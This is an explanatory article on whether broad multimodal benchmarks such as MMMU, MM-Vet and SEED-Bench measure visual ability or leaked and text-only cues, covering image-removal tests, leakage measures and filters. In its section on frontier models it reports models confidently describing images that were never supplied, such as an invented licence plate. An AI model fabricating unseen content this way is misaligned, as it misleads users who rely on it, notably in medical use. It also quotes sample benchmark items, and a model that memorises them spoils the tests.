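# Do broad multimodal benchmarks such as MMMU, MM-Vet and SEED-Bench measure capability or leaked training data?

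## What MMMU, MM-Vet and SEED-Bench ask, and what a score is meant to show

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can be shown a photograph of a street sign and asked what the sign warns against. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An item is one question together with its image, its reference answer and any answer options.

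MMMU, MM-Vet and SEED-Bench are widely used benchmarks that each cover many tasks and summarize the results in one score. Older tests mostly covered a single task, such as captioning a picture. Many people read the score as a measure of how well a model understands images in general. That reading may be wrong, because a model can also do well if its training data contained the questions, if the wording points to the answer, or if the scorer gives credit too easily. Knowing how developers train the models and where the questions came from helps in judging how likely each of these explanations is.

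### How a test question can get into training

Developers build most vision-language models from a text-only model, called the base language model. They attach an image encoder, a network that cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting part then converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the connecting part is a small trained projection and the base language model is Vicuna. BLIP-2 keeps its image encoder frozen and passes visual information on through a lightweight set of trainable "queries", according to *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023).

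Training usually runs in three stages, and benchmark questions can leak in at any of them. During text pretraining, the base language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. If someone has posted a college exam online with its answer key, the training data may well include it. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or parts of them, in a model's training data. In text contamination, only the wording has leaked. A vision-language model can inherit text contamination from its base language model, even if the team that added the image encoder was careful.

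The next stage is image-text alignment, in which the model learns to connect images with their captions. A benchmark's image can enter the training data here without its question. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer questions about images, using a large set of worked examples. At this stage, an item's text and image can enter together, which is image-text contamination. In practice the stages are less distinct, because many developers now mix images in earlier and add reinforcement learning at the end.

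Training data can also raise a score without containing any leaked test items. In *SEED-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the model InstructBLIP led 8 of their 12 categories. One possible reason they give is its 16 million instruction-tuning examples, covering a wide range of tasks. On action recognition, which differs a lot from those examples, InstructBLIP scored less than two points higher than text-only language models. The score alone does not distinguish legitimate practice on similar tasks from illegitimate exposure to the test items.

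### How the makers built the three benchmarks

MMMU, short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning, is a collection of college-level questions with pictures. Yue and colleagues recruited more than 50 university students, some of them co-authors, who gathered questions in their own subjects from textbooks, lecture material and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary. The team excluded law and linguistics because it could not find enough questions with useful images. It collected about 13,000 questions, then removed duplicates and the roughly 10% it rated very easy, which left 11,550 questions in 30 subjects. The images include paintings, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, and the rest are open-ended.

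A typical item appears on *MMMU Pro* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models. It refers to an image of a historical trend and asks which development best explains it: migration into Central Asia, disease spreading along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, or famine after crop failures. A student needs the image to know which trend the question is about, and some medieval history to answer it.

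MMMU was designed with leakage in mind from the start. The students who collected its questions were advised to choose ones whose answers did not appear right beside them, such as questions with answers at the back of the book. This should make it harder for a model to learn question and answer together, but the model could still have been trained on the question text, which in many cases was on a website or in a textbook before the benchmark existed.

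MMMU has 150 development questions for use as examples in a prompt, 900 validation questions for tuning and quick checks, and 10,500 test questions. The test answers stayed private for a little over two years, and developers submitted their models' predictions to a scoring server. The project's code page, MMMU-Benchmark's *MMMU Benchmark*, announced the release of the test answers on 12 February 2026, although an older line on the page still describes them as withheld. Web text collected after that date may therefore contain the test answers as well as the validation answers.

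SEED-Bench is larger and its questions are simpler. It has 19,242 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in nine categories about still images and three about videos. The images come from CC3M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. The videos come from three research datasets: Something-Something-v2 (1,740 clips of everyday actions), Epic-Kitchens 100 (138 long recordings) and Breakfast. One sample question is "Where is the dog located in the living room?", with the options fireplace, table, chair and rug.

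Language models wrote most of this material. For each image, Li and colleagues ran a series of vision programs that produced captions, lists of objects with their coordinates, attributes such as colour, and any legible text. ChatGPT, or GPT-4 for the visual reasoning category, then used this description, without seeing the image, to write a question with one right option and three wrong ones. For the videos, the right answers came from existing human labels, and ChatGPT wrote only the wrong options. Human annotators then answered each question, sorted it into a category, and discarded it if the image did not settle the answer or several options were right.

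Before the human check, Li and colleagues also gave the questions without images to three text-only models and dropped the 5.52% that all three answered correctly. Some of the dropped questions were probably lucky guesses, since three models guessing independently among four options would all be right about 1.6% of the time. More importantly, the filter was mild because it kept any question that only two of the three models answered correctly without the image.

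MM-Vet is much smaller, with 200 images and 218 open-ended questions. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) based it on the idea that realistic tasks require several abilities at once. They name six: recognition, knowledge, reading text in images, spatial awareness, language generation and math. They label each question with the abilities it needs, and 16 combinations occur. In one item, three children are working at a board and the question is "What will the girl on the right write on the board?" The model has to find the right child, read what she has written so far and do the arithmetic.

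The MM-Vet team took 187 images from various websites, ten from an existing dataset on visual common sense, and three from a collection of chest X-rays. The team wrote reference answers for 155 questions and gathered another 50 from the internet. Those 50 are the most likely to have reached a training set before the benchmark appeared. Because the replies are free text, a language model, called the judge model, grades each one against the reference answer and gives it between 0 and 1 point. The final score is the average.

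### Four routes to a correct answer

A model can answer any of these items correctly by using the image, knowing the subject, remembering the item from training, or exploiting a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue in the question, the options or the make-up of the benchmark that allows a correct answer without the image, whether or not the item was in the training data. Models often combine these routes.

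*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) prints two MMMU items that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a text-only model, answered correctly without the image. The first asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, which is represented by a standing figure in a cartoon. Because the question names the Grange, anyone who knows it was an American farmers' movement can choose "Western farmers" from subject knowledge alone, without looking at the cartoon. The second asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, as labelled in a figure. Only one of the four options lists the stages in the biologically correct order, and the model picked it while noting that it could not see the image. This answer relies partly on knowledge of biology and partly on a shortcut left by carelessly built options.

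SEED-Bench's question about the dog needs no specialist knowledge, but a model can still do better than chance without the picture, because dogs lie on rugs more often than on fireplaces. Memorization is harder to detect than this kind of guessing. A model that saw the Silk Road item and its answer key in training gives the same letter as one that interpreted the image, so a single answer is not enough to tell the two apart.

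Whether a route to a correct answer is fair depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that ability. SEED-Bench claims the least of the three benchmarks, only visual comprehension, and treats questions that a text-only model can answer as no help in measuring it. The only fair route to its answers is therefore to use the image, though the visual reasoning category also allows some common sense.

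MMMU is meant to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning together. A model does this when it reads the values off a circuit diagram and applies the right law, so subject knowledge counts, but only in combination with the image. A model that answers the Grange item from knowledge alone gets the full point, but its answer supports only part of the claim. MM-Vet also counts knowledge, along with language generation and math, among its six abilities. Its labels on each question make the claim more exact, because a correct answer to a question labelled for recognition and knowledge should have required both. Correct answers that come from shortcuts or remembered items don't support any of the three benchmarks' claims.

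Yue and colleagues offered some evidence that MMMU requires the image. They gave text-only models the text from the pictures, or captions written by LLaVA-1.5, and saw no notable improvement. They concluded that the questions require interpreting image and text together. This evidence is limited, because a 2023 captioning model may have left out whatever mattered in a technical diagram. They also had experts review 150 wrong answers from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time. The experts attributed 35% of the errors to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. This is good evidence that the questions challenge all three abilities. But the review covered only wrong answers, so it can't show how many right answers came from recall or shortcuts.

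The full title of the MMMU paper mentions "Expert AGI", a level at which an AI system matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across many tasks. According to the paper, a strong MMMU score should be necessary for that level but is not sufficient, because experts' work goes beyond college exams and no direct mapping connects the score to that percentile.

### Reading a score: chance and sampling error

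Someone who guesses on a four-option test gets about a quarter of it right, so a raw score overstates what a model can do. The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Random guessing would be expected to score 23.9% on the MMMU test set. GPT-4V scored 55.7% in the original paper, and correcting for guessing lowers this to (0.557 − 0.239) / (1 − 0.239) = 42%. The best open models of the time scored about 34%, or 13% after correction. GPT-4V's raw score was therefore almost two thirds higher than theirs, but its corrected score was about three times as high. The same correction lowers the top model's score in the early SEED-Bench results from 53.4% to 38%, and that of Vicuna, which was given no images, from 28.5% to about 5%. MM-Vet needs hardly any correction, because random guesses at open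 questions almost never score.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two obviously wrong options scores higher than random guessing would, without any real understanding, and the correction does not remove that gain. The position of the right answers can also help. On MMMU's validation set, random choice scores 22.1%, while always choosing the most frequent option scores 26.8%.

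A score also depends on which questions happened to make it into the test. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items measures this uncertainty:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on the 900 items in MMMU's validation set has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900) = 0.01, or one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, or roughly plus or minus 2 points. Two models that score 89% and 90% are therefore level for most purposes.

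The margin of error differs greatly among the three benchmarks. For a model scoring near 50% on all of SEED-Bench, it is about 0.7 points, which is probably a slight underestimate because questions about the same image are not independent. Text recognition, one of the benchmark's categories, has only 85 questions, so a model scoring 40% there has a margin of about 10 points.

With 218 questions, MM-Vet has a margin of error of up to 6 points for a model scoring around 70%. Its published tables can mislead because they attach a much smaller margin to each total, such as 26.4 ± 0.1 for a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. Yu and colleagues obtained the ±0.1 by having GPT-4 grade the same answers five times, so it reflects only the grader's inconsistency. The choice of questions adds a margin of nearly 6 points for that model.

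The standard error also doesn't cover mistakes in processing the answers. *Learning to Look* (2026) describes a model that scored 8.9% on 425 MMMU validation items because the default software could not find the chosen letter in its long replies. With better extraction rules, the same saved replies scored 55.1%. A score as low as 8.9% is a useful sign of an error, since even a model with no ability should score about 22% by chance. A smaller error that leaves the score above chance is harder to notice.

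### Where scores stand now

Vals AI's page, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64%, Claude Opus 5 at 89.88% and Claude Fable 5 at 89.31% on the four-option form of MMMU-Pro, a stricter revision of MMMU. For a while, lists circulated with these figures labelled as MMMU results, but they are not scores on the original 900 validation questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) had listed the identical 89.31% under the name MMMU in June, so the older label most likely refers to the same run.

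The model accuracies below come from Vals AI, and the student accuracies come from Yue and colleagues. The other two columns are calculated from the formulas above, using 1,730 questions and a chance level of 24.9% for the models, and 900 questions and a chance level of 22.1% for the students.

| | Accuracy | Corrected for chance | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.64% | 87.5% | ±1.4 points |
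| Claude Opus 5 | 89.88% | 86.5% | ±1.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.31% | 85.8% | ±1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.08% | 85.5% | ±1.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.84% | 85.1% | ±1.5 points |
| Best student experts (original MMMU) | 88.6% | 85.4% | ±2.1 points |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 64.01% | 52.1% | ±2.3 points |

First and third place are 23 questions apart, a gap that would be within the noise if the two results were independent. Because the models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but it needs the individual answers. Claude Fable 5 also refuses some questions under Anthropic's safety policies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, retry those questions, so a small part of the score may come from the older model.

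Some scores further down the table are not reliable measures of ability. Qwen 3.5 Plus is last with 22.77%, slightly below chance, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash reaches 81.91%. A technical failure, perhaps in reading the answers, is a much more plausible explanation for this gap than a difference in ability.

The human figure comes from 90 college seniors, three for each subject, who answered the 900 validation questions and could consult their textbooks. The weakest group scored 76.2%, the middle group 82.6% and the strongest 88.6%. Vals AI concludes that the leading models have slightly passed the upper end of reported human expert performance. This matches the numbers, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 2.0 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 2.5 points. The students also answered the original questions, and Yue and colleagues estimated human performance on MMMU-Pro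 from those answers without retesting anyone. It is safer to say that the best models now match strong final-year students on exam questions of this type, though they may not reach their answers in the same way.

More recent models have not raised the top score. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a leaderboard from another independent tester, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. In Vals AI's table, 25 models score between 85% and 91%. This is saturation, which means that nearly all current models solve a benchmark and it no longer separates them. Vals AI has therefore archived the test and no longer runs it on new models.

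Of the three original benchmarks, large developers have kept reporting MMMU the longest. AI Stats, an aggregator, lists developers' own figures of 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025, 85.4% for Seed 2.0 Pro in February 2026 and 86% for Qwen 3.6 Plus in April 2026. There seem to be no comparable recent figures for MM-Vet or SEED-Bench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes none of the three in its launch tables for the company's September 2026 model. Its tests involving images are closer to particular jobs, such as finding elements on a screen, operating a computer, computer-aided design and transcribing sheet music.

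## Tests that remove the image

A direct way to check whether a benchmark depends on its images is to remove them. The tester gives the model the same questions and answer options without the images and scores its answers as usual. If every question needed its image, the model could only guess, and this image-removed accuracy would fall to chance, about 22% on MMMU's validation set and 24% on SEED-Bench. Any points the model still gets come from luck, subject knowledge, a shortcut or memory of the item.

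Early visual question answering datasets already had this fault, because models could answer many of the questions from language habits alone. Researchers responded with a rebalanced dataset in 2017 and a test set with deliberately shifted answer patterns in 2018, as Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*

### The first broad measurements

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, found the same weakness in the newer benchmarks that cover many tasks. They gave 22 text-only language models the questions from six benchmarks, including MMMU's validation set and the still-image part of SEED-Bench. They also tested 16 vision-language models on the same questions with and without the images.

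Google's GeminiPro, a text-only model, answered 42.9% of the MMMU questions correctly. GeminiPro-Vision, the version that accepts images, scored 44.4% with the images, only 1.5 points more. The gap was much larger on SEED-Bench, where GeminiPro scored 35.5% and GeminiPro-Vision scored 64.3% with images.

Some questions in the six benchmarks can be answered without the image. One asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle", and another asks for the capital of Nebraska. Chen and colleagues counted the questions that at least six of eight strong language models answered correctly without the image. These made up 57.2% of ScienceQA (school science questions), 46.2% of AI2D (questions about diagrams), and about a fifth of MMMU. If eight models guessed independently among four options, six or more would be right on only about 0.4% of questions, so luck explains very little of these results.

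The team then used the same six benchmarks to build MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions meant to be unanswerable without the image. They started with 22,401 questions and dropped every one that three or more of the eight language models had answered correctly. Three human experts reviewed the remaining 11,607 and chose the final set. The filter worked as intended, since the best text-only model scored 26.4% on MMStar, against 24.6% for random choice.

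The filter also removed many good questions. Eight random guessers would push about 32% of four-option questions over the limit, and the filter removed 48%. Losing good questions does little harm when there are plenty to choose from, but the share removed is not an estimate of the share that was faulty.

### Multimodal gain and leakage

A high image-removed accuracy doesn't show whether a model picked up its answers during text pretraining or later, during training on images and text together. Chen and colleagues defined two measures to separate these cases:

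multimodal gain = score with image − score without image

multimodal leakage = max(0, score without image − score of the base language model)

Gain is the number of points the image adds. Leakage is the number of points by which the vision-language model, still without images, outscores its base language model on the same questions. If it scores higher, the additional training must have taught it something useful about the text, which Chen and colleagues took to be leaked test items. If it scores lower, leakage is set to zero.

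Their most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. On MMMU, Mixtral scored 25.7%, while Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them. Its gain from seeing the images was therefore 1.2 points (44.8 − 43.6), and its leakage, the amount by which it beat Mixtral without them, was 17.9 points (43.6 − 25.7). On this reading, the model had learned a great deal about MMMU's questions but almost nothing about interpreting the images.

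The calculation relies on the base score being a fair measure of what the base language model knows, and the paper's own tables give reason to doubt that it is. Chen and colleagues tested the text-only models with the bare question and again with two worked examples added to the prompt. They found the results more stable with the examples, which reduced refusals and showed the models how to format their answers. They still used the bare question for the leakage figures, so that the base language model and the vision-language model were tested under the same conditions. The table below repeats the calculation using the base score with two examples.

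| | Base score, bare question | Base score, two examples | Image removed | Leakage as published | Leakage recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx-X-MoE on MMMU | 25.7 | 35.1 | 43.6 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4V on SEED-Bench | 10.1 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 18.3 | 1.6 |
| Monkey-Chat on SEED-Bench | 7.6 | 32.6 | 36.1 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL on SEED-Bench | 13.4 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 | 2.4 |
| TinyLLaVA on SEED-Bench | 26.4 | 6.9 | 37.2 | 10.8 | 30.3 |

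GPT-4 Turbo, which the paper treats as GPT-4V's base language model, scored 10.1% on SEED-Bench, far below the 24.3% expected from random choice. A model scores that badly by declining to answer questions about a picture it hasn't received, or by answering in a form the scoring rules don't cover, rather than through ignorance. GPT-4V without images scored 28.4%, about four points above chance, so there was hardly any success for leakage to explain. The published leakage of 18.3 points is the difference between the two models' scores, and it mostly measures how often GPT-4 Turbo failed to give a usable answer.

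The problem can also inflate apparent leakage. TinyLLaVA's base language model, Phi-2, scored much lower with the two examples than without them, and using the lower score would nearly triple TinyLLaVA's apparent leakage. Any base score below chance is a reason to distrust the leakage figure calculated from it.

The two-example results cover the base language models of 14 of the 16 vision-language models. Measured against these results, leakage is at most 5.7 points on SEED-Bench for every model except TinyLLaVA, and at most 3.5 points on MMMU for every model except TinyLLaVA and Sphinx-X-MoE. This comparison isn't perfectly fair either, since only the base language models received the examples, but it removes most of the evidence for widespread leakage during image-text training.

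Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain Sphinx-X-MoE's remaining 8.5 points, since the margin of error for a difference between two scores on 900 questions is about 4.5 points. The result could come from leaked MMMU items or from extensive training on other exam questions, which would improve both the model's knowledge and its handling of answer options. The leakage formula does not distinguish between these two causes.

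Gain also has more than one possible explanation. Across the 16 models, images added an average of 33.7 points on SEED-Bench but only 5.8 on MMMU. Chen and colleagues suggested this was because MMMU's subjects overlapped less with the models' training data. But many MMMU questions may not need their images, or the models of early 2024 may not have read circuit diagrams or medical scans well enough to benefit from them. Testing more capable models helps to separate these explanations, because they should gain more from the images if the images matter.

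### Frontier models without images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, repeated the test on four leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The title refers to the models' tendency, which makes the test possible, to often describe an image that nobody has supplied. In a separate trial with 200 questions about missing images, the tested models did this more than 60% of the time on average, without any sign of doubt. When asked for the number on a license plate in a missing image, Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas plate and gave its characters.

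The researchers removed the images from six benchmarks but kept the prompts unchanged, so the instructions still told the model to answer from the image. Three of the benchmarks are general: MMMU-Pro and the video benchmarks Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The other three are medical or biological: VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for expert medical questions. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their normal accuracy.

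This ratio overstates how much a model can infer from the text, because it doesn't correct for guessing. The effect is largest on yes/no questions, and VQA-RAD consists of 430 of them. Suppose a model answers 75% correctly with the images and guesses at random without them. It keeps 50/75, or 67%, of its accuracy even though it has inferred nothing from the text. On a five-option test, the same model would keep only 27% by guessing.

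Asadi and colleagues report enough detail to correct the MMMU-Pro ratio for chance. They used the four-option version, for which chance level is 24.9%. The last column below subtracts this from both scores before dividing.

| MMMU-Pro | With image | Image removed | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
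| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected figures are still high. All three models score 20 to 25 points above chance on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer. But the correction undermines one of the paper's main claims, that in every case the models scored more points without the image than the image added. With the points expected from guessing subtracted, the claim holds on MMMU-Pro for Gemini-2.5-Pro but not for GPT-5.1 or Gemini-3-Pro. The paper's uncorrected figures also contradict the claim in two cases. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points.

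Images also raise scores far more than they did for the models of 2024. They added 18 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 28 for GPT-5.1 and 36 for Gemini-3-Pro, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4V on the original MMMU. Part of the increase comes from MMMU-Pro's stricter choice of questions. The rest is probably due to models getting better at using images, which would mean that the small gains of 2024 partly reflected weak vision and not only weak questions.

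### How the wording of the prompt changes the result

A model's accuracy without the image depends on what the tester tells it. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and tested GPT-5.1 both without mentioning the removal and with a prompt that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess and a reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt disclosed the missing image and asked for a guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with silent removal in 23, higher with the request to guess in five, and the same in two.

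Benchmark builders often ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need their images. If this result holds for other models, that method misses some of those questions. The researchers suggest that a model behaving as though it can see an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it guesses openly, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. The experiment used only one model, and the added instruction changed two things at once by telling the model that the image was missing and asking for a written reason.

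Gemini-3-Pro also scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the structure of these datasets from public training questions and leaked test items. This is some evidence that the model was familiar with the benchmarks, though not necessarily with individual questions. A model can also infer from the name "MicroVQA" that the picture comes from a microscope. Testing an invented name that gives the same hint would help separate this effect from familiarity. Every prompt in the main experiment named the benchmark, which probably raised the scores without images.

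### B-Clean and what it removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models on an existing benchmark. The tester first runs every model in the group without images, then removes any question that at least one model answered correctly. All the models then answer the remaining questions with the images restored. The tester can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and drop any others that model can answer, but the researchers didn't do this for their published results.

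The filter was applied to three benchmarks with three models. In the table below, the model rows give accuracy in percent before and after cleaning. The row for random guessing is calculated from the number of answer options, which is four for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before and after | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
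| Share removed | 75.3% | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Share three random guessers would remove | 57.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |

Removing three quarters of a benchmark is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because a question is removed if any model answers it correctly, even by luck. DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) gives the probability that at least one of M models guessing at random among N options is right as 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M. For three models and four options, that is 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%, so three models with no knowledge would have removed more than half of MMMU-Pro.

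The models scored above chance without the images, and they tended to get the same questions right. If their correct answers had been independent, three models with these scores would have removed about 85% of MMMU-Pro, rather than 75%. The overlap suggests that some questions contain usable cues or test widely known facts.

Cleaning also changes the kind of question that remains. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 37 of 240 questions correctly (15.4%), whereas random guessing would be expected to produce 48 correct answers. The shortfall is only just outside what luck could explain, but the filter's design gives a good reason to expect it. The filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 answered wrongly without the image. If the model still can't interpret the image when it is restored and relies on the wording instead, it will tend to choose the same option as before, which is always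 wrong on the cleaned set. A model that gets no information from the images could therefore score close to zero.

The filter removed questions the model had answered correctly by luck or through shortcuts, but it also removed easy questions the model could have answered from the image, and it kept questions on which the text had misled the model. The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore doesn't mean that 46 points of the original score were undeserved.

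Asadi and colleagues report that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped second and third place, while Gemini-3-Pro stayed first. After cleaning, the two models that swapped were five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM, where they had been about eight apart out of 2,000 before cleaning. Sampling error could easily account for gaps this small. The clear change was on MMMU-Pro, where one model's eight-point lead over the other disappeared.

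The researchers warn against treating scores on a cleaned benchmark as absolute, or comparing them with scores of models that were not used in the cleaning. That comparison would be unfair because the filter chose questions that the other models had failed, without testing the new model on them.

### Allowing for luck and refusals

*DatBench* uses a more careful rule. It ran 27 vision-language models without images on 33 datasets. It removed an open question if even one model solved it, because a lucky guess is very unlikely there. It removed a multiple-choice question only if a larger number of models solved it. Without that allowance almost nothing would have been left, since 27 random guessers would together solve 99.96% of four-option questions. Even so, the filter removed 72% of the items in the category for general image understanding. *DatBench* reports a similar figure, over 70%,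 for VQA-v2, which researchers had rebalanced in 2017 to fix the problem of questions that can be answered without the image.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three smaller models on MMStar with and without images. For each of 303 questions, or 20.2% of the benchmark, the models' average accuracy was the same both times. To estimate how many such ties would occur by chance, the researchers shuffled the image-removed results among the questions 999 times. This kept each model's overall score but broke the link between a question's two results. The shuffled data produced ties on 17.0% of questions on average, and no shuffle reached 20.2%.

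The real excess is therefore 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions. It is largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where background knowledge can most easily replace the picture. There was no excess on questions about the general look of an image. A tie doesn't necessarily mean that a question is too easy. All three models got 164 of the 303 tied questions wrong both with and without the image, and all three got only 26 right without it. MMStar appears to work as intended, at least for models of this size.

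Refusals also distort this test. Without images, gpt-5-nano, one of the three models, gave no readable option letter on 67.5% of the questions, compared with 1.1% for Ristretto-3B. When Degtiarev and colleagues left gpt-5-nano out, the excess rose from 3.2 to 7.7 points. A model that often refuses to answer without images makes a benchmark look more dependent on its images than it is. The same effect lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on SEED-Bench and inflated GPT-4V's leakage. Any published accuracy without images should be reported with the refusal rate.

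Yes/no questions were a problem for this method too. HallusionBench includes labels for which questions depend on the image, but the size of a question's gain predicted these labels no better than chance. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore limit their method to questions with four options.

Other results from 2026 vary widely with the material. For 46.1% of the questions across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 points, depending on the domain. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that a model can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image, and attributes some of them to clumsy wording. For example, asking what is unusual about the color of a rose makes a model more likely to answer black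 or white. Questions can be written without this weakness. On the new benchmark by Singla and colleagues, models lose 34 to 61 points on even the easiest type of question when the image is removed.

### Does success without the image count against a benchmark?

*Mirage* attracted attention well beyond the research community. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper damning in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, and singled out its trained text-only model, which ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without being given any X-rays. There doesn't seem to be a published point-by-point rebuttal, and the best available reply is based on what MMMU is designed to test.

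MMMU is meant to test subject knowledge, among other things, and a chemistry student who can answer an exam question without looking at the figure has shown real knowledge of chemistry. Several results suggest that such knowledge accounts for much of models' success on MMMU. Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, which they attribute mostly to knowledge from pretraining. *MMGist* (2026) reports a similar 51.2%.

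*KMMMU* (2026), which presents a Korean counterpart to MMMU, also found that some questions remained solvable without their images. This happened because the text already gave the decisive conditions, because a person with the right training could rule out the other options, or because a standard diagram was easy to reconstruct from the numbers. The paper concludes that a question can come with an image without strictly needing it. Real exams contain many questions like this. For example, a physics problem may describe a slope and a weight in full and then add a sketch for convenience.

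Asadi and colleagues reject this defense in advance. They argue that a well-behaved model should ask for the missing image, and that a high score from text alone is "not expected behavior" because multimodal benchmarks exist to measure visual understanding. Their first argument is weak as a criticism of these results, because the prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks told the model, "You MUST select exactly one answer." A model that asked for the image would have broken its instructions. A forced-choice exam is therefore a poor way to measure whether a model silently invents an X-ray, although doing so is a serious fault in a medical assistant.

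Their second argument is stronger, but its strength varies by benchmark. It applies fully to SEED-Bench, which claims to measure only visual understanding, though the 2024 measurements suggest that the problem there is modest. Without images, the vision-language models in that study scored between 19.5% and 41.7%, compared with 24.3% for random choice. For MMMU, the argument applies only to the part of the claim that concerns images. Neither Chen's nor Asadi's team tested MM-Vet. Its open-ended questions are hard to answer correctly by guessing, so a score without images would be easier to interpret there than on the other two.

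*DatBench* points out that a benchmark full of questions that need only text favors the vision-language model with the stronger language component. A developer could improve the image encoder and see little change in the score, or switch to a more knowledgeable base language model and appear to have improved the model's vision.

A model that can identify the Grange's supporters from general knowledge may still use the cartoon when it is there, so these results don't show that models ignore the images they are given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an output alone can't reveal whether the model relied on the picture, so its tests compare answers with and without the image as an indirect sign. Asadi and colleagues likewise say they do not claim that models never use images.

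Still, there are good reasons to suspect that models sometimes ignore images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains how training allows this. The language component is already well trained when this training starts, so it can predict many answers from the question alone, which leaves little pressure on the visual component to improve. A model that ignores the image can therefore reach nearly as low a training error as one that uses it. The training data also never include a missing or mismatched image, so the model isn't taught to object to one.

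### What the test can reveal about memorization

Accuracy without images gives a rough upper bound on how much of a model's score comes from memorized question text and answers. A model that remembers a question's wording together with its answer should be able to recall the answer without the picture. If it tries every question and still scores close to chance, text contamination can't be contributing much to its benchmark score. GPT-4V nearly fits this case, with 28.4% on SEED-Bench without images, provided it didn't refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

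A high score is much less informative, because knowledge, shortcuts and memorized text can all contribute to it without the image. GPT-4o can answer half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, a result equally compatible with widespread text contamination and with none. The excess in MMStar is in mathematics and science, which doesn't settle the matter either, since a model can reason from the text in these subjects, and their exam questions also circulate online with answers. Degtiarev and colleagues say that their method can't single out one cause.

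The test also cannot detect memorization that depends on the image. A model trained on an item's image, question and answer together may need the image to recall the answer. It would then fail without the image and succeed with it, just like a model that understands the image. Its multimodal gain would be large and its multimodal leakage could be zero, so this image-text contamination would improve its results on the measures designed to expose leakage.

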